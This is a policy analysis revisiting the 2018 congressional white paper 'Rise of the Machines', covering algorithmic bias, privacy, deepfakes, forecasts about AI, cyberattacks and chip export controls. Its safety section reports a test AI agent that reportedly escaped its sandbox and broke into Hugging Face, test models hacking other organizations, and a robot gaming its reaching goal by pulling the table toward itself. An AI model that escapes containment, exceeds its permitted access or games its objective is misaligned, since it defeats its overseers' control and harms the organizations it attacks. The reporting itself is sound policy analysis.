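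Compliance was poor from the start. Agencies had to publish their first plans in September 2024 and update them every two years until 2036, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. FedScoop initially found 22 plans, and OMB did not comment when asked how many agencies had met the deadline.

In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) found that only about half of agencies had complied, and that the published plans revealed too little about the systems in use. Tobin-Miyaji worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group whose letter on fairness Hurd and Kelly had quoted. The newer memorandum may not help, since the Federation of American Scientists noted that it gives each agency more discretion, which makes consistent implementation harder.

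### The dispute over the sentencing study

None of these memoranda applies to the white paper's main example of bias. COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica studied, was used in Broward County, Florida, and OMB has no authority over county courts. Hurd and Kelly had also addressed their advice to state and local agencies, but federal policy on government algorithms applied only to federal agencies.

The example was also more disputed than Hurd and Kelly acknowledged when they called the algorithm "racially biased and inaccurate". ProPublica based its finding on defendants who did not reoffend within two years. Among them, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk.

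Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that a rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating in ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct, and an example shows how this is possible. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. Suppose also that a tool rates 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group as high-risk, and that 60 percent of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

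- In the first group it rates 500 people as high risk, 300 of them correctly. The other 200 are mistakes, which is 40 percent of the 500 people who would not have reoffended.
- In the second group it rates 300 people as high risk, 180 of them correctly. The other 120 are mistakes, which is 17 percent of the 700 people who would not have reoffended.

The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure and much harsher on the first by ProPublica's. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in "Fair prediction with disparate impact" (2017) that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose ratings are equally reliable for both cannot also have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed reoffenders in each group. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and inspecting the algorithm cannot settle that. Buchanan made a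 similar point to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology in April 2018, saying that much of the work of detecting bias is defining it.

Inspection is still worthwhile, and Etzioni's objection to it looks weak in this case. In "The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism" (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of past convictions. Both were about 65 percent accurate. A court that switched to the formula would have gained transparency with almost no loss of accuracy.

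### Privacy

Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. It came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor. A successor stalled in 2024. Members disagreed mainly about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue.

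Hurd and Kelly asked only for a review of existing privacy law, with updates where necessary. There is no sign of a systematic review across the government, but the FTC has updated rules under two of the laws Hurd and Kelly listed. In 2021 it tightened data security rules for financial companies, including credit reporting agencies such as Equifax, and required them to encrypt customer information.

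In 2025 the FTC revised its rules on children's online privacy to require companies to get separate parental consent before they give a child's data to others to train AI. That covers much of what Etzioni asked for in 2018 for the talking Barbie. Biden's 2023 order told NIST to write guidelines for judging claims about differential privacy, the technique Buchanan preferred. NIST published the final version in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

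### Malicious use

Item 7 required little, and administrations of both parties did at least that much. Vought told agencies to watch for "adversarial use of AI" against the companies they regulate. Under Biden, NIST drafted advice for developers on preventing misuse of powerful models.

Congress went further on deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images, video or audio of real people. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the short deadline would lead platforms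 to delete lawful material without checking it.

The act deals with a harm that Etzioni had mentioned at the first hearing, fake pornography of celebrities. The white paper's concern was political disinformation campaigns that used videos of people "making statements that they never made." The act covers such videos only if the images are intimate.

Regulators have applied older laws to political fakes, as Hurd and Kelly advised. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls covers AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. That September, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a new rule on AI, because the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies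 regardless of the technology. But the ban applies only to candidates and people connected with campaigns, so it would not apply to a foreign government that posts a fake video online.

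## How well did the expectations about AI hold up?

Hurd and Kelly made few predictions of their own. They wrote that AI would probably be a key driver of economic growth and could "disrupt every sector of society", but gave no dates. The dated forecasts came from the studies they cited and from witnesses answering questions at the hearings.

### General AI

At a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology in February 2018, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked at MIT's AI lab in the 1990s, asked the witnesses how soon a machine would pass the Turing test. The test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Amir Khosrowshahi said it would take more than 20 years. Charles Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Oren Etzioni called the test "a test of human gullibility" and expected a machine to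 pass much sooner, but he thought true human-level intelligence was 20 to 25 years away or more. Ian Buck compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and, when Massie pressed him, guessed "decades".

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" appeared in 2025, seven years after the white paper. In the study, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent.

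Khosrowshahi was therefore wrong by at least 13 years. Isbell was also wrong, since he is still alive. Buck was wrong if he meant the Turing test, but he spoke right after Etzioni and may have been thinking of human-level intelligence. Etzioni was right about the timing and probably about the gullibility. GPT-4.5 did so well only when Jones and Bergen told it to play a particular sort of person. Without those instructions, judges picked it as the human 36 percent of the time.

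Terah Lyons's forecast failed even sooner. When Hurd asked her in April for the next technical milestone, she named systems that could handle more general tasks and told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that they were "probably decades" away. She cautioned that she was not close to the technical research. Etzioni had described the same goal in February as a system that works across many tasks without retraining for each one. OpenAI's GPT-3 did this in 2020, though unreliably. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic.

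Khosrowshahi also offered a "guarantee" that in five years AI would use something other than neural networks, the layered programs that learn from data. Five years later the leading system, GPT-4, was a neural network, and today's leading models still are.

Etzioni's forecast puts human-level intelligence in 2038 at the earliest, but progress has been fast. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. These tasks are mostly in software, but models have also improved at other work. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic (November 2026) reported that its model matched or beat a human professional on 41.3 percent of a set of real freelance projects.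 The best system in October 2025 did so on 2.5 percent.

Hurd and Kelly set general AI aside in a single sentence of the white paper. The leading models of 2026 meet their definition of general AI, so most of the AI that Congress now debates is the kind the paper left out.

"Rise of the Machines" did report expert opinion fairly. In March 2018, James Kurose of the NSF told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that matching an 18-month-old child's ability to carry learning from one setting to another was still a "grand challenge". John Everett of DARPA said that machines that think for themselves were very far from reality. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, three months before the white paper, but few people outside the field noticed.

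This defense holds for timing but not for safety, which witnesses had raised without giving a date. Ben Buchanan told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that the risk of AI systems behaving dangerously was "still quite severe" and that researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of it. Jack Clark described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle but that learned to pull the table toward itself instead, which met the goal in a way nobody wanted. Hurd and Kelly wrote about people who misuse AI and systems that learn bias from their data, but not about AI that acts in ways its developers never intended.

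That omission looks serious after the summer of 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was an agent it had been testing, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. In a second letter, published in August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) said the model was supposed to have no internet access and had reportedly escaped through a previously unknown security flaw. The office added that Anthropic had also announced that its test models had hacked other organizations.

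Members of Congress now discuss such risks more openly. In March 2018, Hurd said he was shocked by how many people were scared of AI, and partly blamed the movies. At the April hearing, Darrell Issa played a recording of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to make a point about whether people can question an algorithm. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a subcommittee's roundtable on AI had taken "a turn toward the existential".

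### China's research spending

The National Science Board forecast that China would pass the United States in R&D spending by the end of 2018. Hurd and Kelly repeated the forecast, but it proved wrong. The board's later figures, adjusted for price differences between the countries, put American spending in 2019 at $656 billion and Chinese spending at $526 billion. In 2021 the United States was still ahead, by $806 billion to $668 billion. China was catching up, however, and by the OECD's estimate its spending had reached about 96 percent of the American level in 2023.

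Hurd and Kelly also printed a chart that they said showed "China's rapidly growing investment in AI", but it almost certainly showed investment in all R&D. The sources they cited beside it cover all R&D, and Kelly had cited the same forecast in March, when she used a chart to make the same argument to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology.

For AI alone, however, Stanford University's AI Index, which Hurd and Kelly had recommended as a way to track the field, put private investment in the United States at $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as in China. These figures exclude government money, which matters more in China, but the gap is too large to fit the white paper's view that the United States was losing its lead through lack of investment. The paper's more cautious claim, that American leadership was "no longer guaranteed", has held up better. The strongest models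 are still American, but the best Chinese ones are only some months behind.

### Jobs and growth

The white paper cited three main estimates of how many jobs AI might affect. They came from Oxford researchers, the consulting firm McKinsey and the OECD, and they measured different things.

| Estimate | What it measured | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 47 percent (Oxford, 2013) | US jobs in occupations that computers could probably take over | Perhaps a decade or two |
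| Up to one-third (McKinsey, 2017) | US and German workers who might need a new occupation if automation spread quickly | 2030 |
| 14 percent (OECD, 2018) | Jobs in 32 countries whose tasks were more than 70 percent likely to be automatable | No date |

The Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, asked experts whether computers could do 70 occupations and used a statistical model to extend the answers to 702. The OECD looked at what individual workers did. Its estimate was lower largely because people with the same job title often do different things, some of them hard to automate. Neither study predicted how many people would lose their jobs, since an employer might not automate a task even if it could.

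Hurd and Kelly presented the OECD's figure as an example of research showing that AI could "improve and increase jobs", but it is an estimate of how many jobs are at risk.

None of the three estimates has clearly failed, because the Oxford period runs to about 2033, McKinsey's date is 2030 and the OECD gave no date. But mass unemployment has not happened, so it would have been badly wrong to read 47 percent as a forecast of it by now. "1m+ missing jobs" (Axios, November 2026) reported a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, or about 1 percent of all American jobs. The researchers traced the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and named AI only as a possible cause.

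The witnesses disagreed about which jobs would disappear first. Gary Shapiro told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that most "really unpleasant, unsafe jobs" would disappear, such as making pizza dough in cold, sterile rooms. Buchanan expected repetitive work to disappear first, including work that takes "intellectual fire power". The early evidence favors Buchanan. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

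Isbell predicted in February 2018 that AI would replace many of the country's 3 million truck and taxi drivers and 3 million cashiers, but he gave no date. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most drivers still have their jobs.

It is also too early to judge the forecasts of economic growth. Buck cited an estimate that AI would add $8 trillion to the US economy by 2035, and Shapiro cited one that it would add more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. So far the gains are uneven. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

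### Cyberattacks and deepfakes

Hurd and Kelly relied on a study that predicted AI would make cyberattacks more effective and harder to attribute. The white paper also cited a 2017 survey in which 62 percent of security experts expected attackers to use AI within a year. Cylance, which ran the survey, sold AI-based security software and had a commercial interest in the result.

Strong public evidence took much longer to appear. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. This case supports the prediction about effectiveness better than the one about attribution, because the attackers used a commercial service whose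 owner could monitor them.

Tests in 2026 found that AI models had become much better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) that both OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed attempt, without human help. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to attack. But an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded on the same network.

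*Senators urge White House action as AI cyber threats escalate* (Miller, 2026) reported in November that senators had warned the Trump administration that AI-enabled threats were catching up with American defenses. Clark and Buchanan were more careful in 2018, when they told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that nobody yet knew whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, a question that is still unsettled. In October 2026, for example, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, fixed two critical flaws that security researchers had found with AI.

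The warning about deepfakes has come true. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualized images of real people, which led several governments to investigate.

Hurd and Kelly expected AI to make political disinformation "exponentially more convincing" and to find the people most likely to believe it. The Record described more modest results in "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT" (October 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators got nearly 100 articles published or republished under false names, but their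 AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. Both groups depended on older methods too, such as a front organization with real staff.

### Export controls

Issa asked Clark in April 2018 whether the Commerce Department needed new powers to restrict exports of AI, as it had for satellites and nuclear technology. Clark told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that export and arms controls "do not really apply here". He reasoned that AI was software that ran on consumer hardware and used math that 17-year-olds learn in every country. He concluded that governments had no specific thing to control and should work on shared norms instead. Issa replied that he might see it differently.

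Clark was mostly right about software but wrong about hardware. Buck had already told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that graphics processors cut the training time for an image-recognition system from months to about a day. In May 2018, a month after Clark testified, OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. At that rate, the most advanced systems would soon need thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies could make.

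The Biden administration based its policy on this bottleneck. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it closed several loopholes a year later. Trump has since loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026, but it still barred sales of Nvidia's newest chips.

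The controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek still released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. Clark was partly right, because anyone can download such models and customs officers cannot prevent it.

China has now proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, where controls would have little effect.

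Clark changed his position. He left OpenAI and in 2021 helped found Anthropic, which has lobbied for tighter chip controls. In June 2025 he returned to the House as an Anthropic executive and urged members of its committee on competition with China to keep China from getting advanced chips. Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but the evidence on computing power was a good reason for the change.

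### Buchanan and Hurd

In 2018, Buchanan advised Congress to study subjects, such as AI, that were important but not yet urgent. He joined the Biden White House in 2021, became its special adviser on AI, and was working on its AI policy when it issued the 2023 executive order. By 2025 he thought AI was urgent. In a March interview that year with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, he said that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive during Trump's second term, and he defended the chip controls.

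Hurd's views changed the most. The week the white paper came out, he said general AI would not arrive until people had "fully realized the capabilities of Quantum Computing", and called the existing technology "dumb AI". His interviewer pointed out that nuclear power plants are regulated and asked whether general AI would need similar controls. "The short answer is I don't know," Hurd said, according to OODA Loop's *The Future of AI Policy is Largely Unwritten*. He thought there was time to debate it.

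OpenAI (2021) announced in May 2021 that Hurd had joined its board. As a board member, he attended a briefing on the system that became GPT-4, and later wrote that it "freaked out" even him, after two decades in national security. He called GPT-4 a first step toward artificial general intelligence. It ran on conventional chips, without quantum computing.

Hurd left OpenAI's board in June 2023 to run for president. In early 2024, after the board had fired chief executive Sam Altman and then taken him back, Hurd argued in Politico Magazine that general AI could have consequences as irreversible as nuclear war. POLITICO Tech's *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI* described him as warning that AI was too powerful to leave to a few Silicon Valley companies.

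Hurd still wanted to hold AI to existing laws, as the white paper had, but he now also wanted developers to get a permit through NIST before releasing a powerful model, according to The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*. He pointed out that companies already need a permit for a nuclear plant, or even for a parking lot. He had been unable to answer that comparison in 2018. He said permits would ensure that powerful systems met "safe, reliable and agreed upon standards", though experts had not yet agreed on any.
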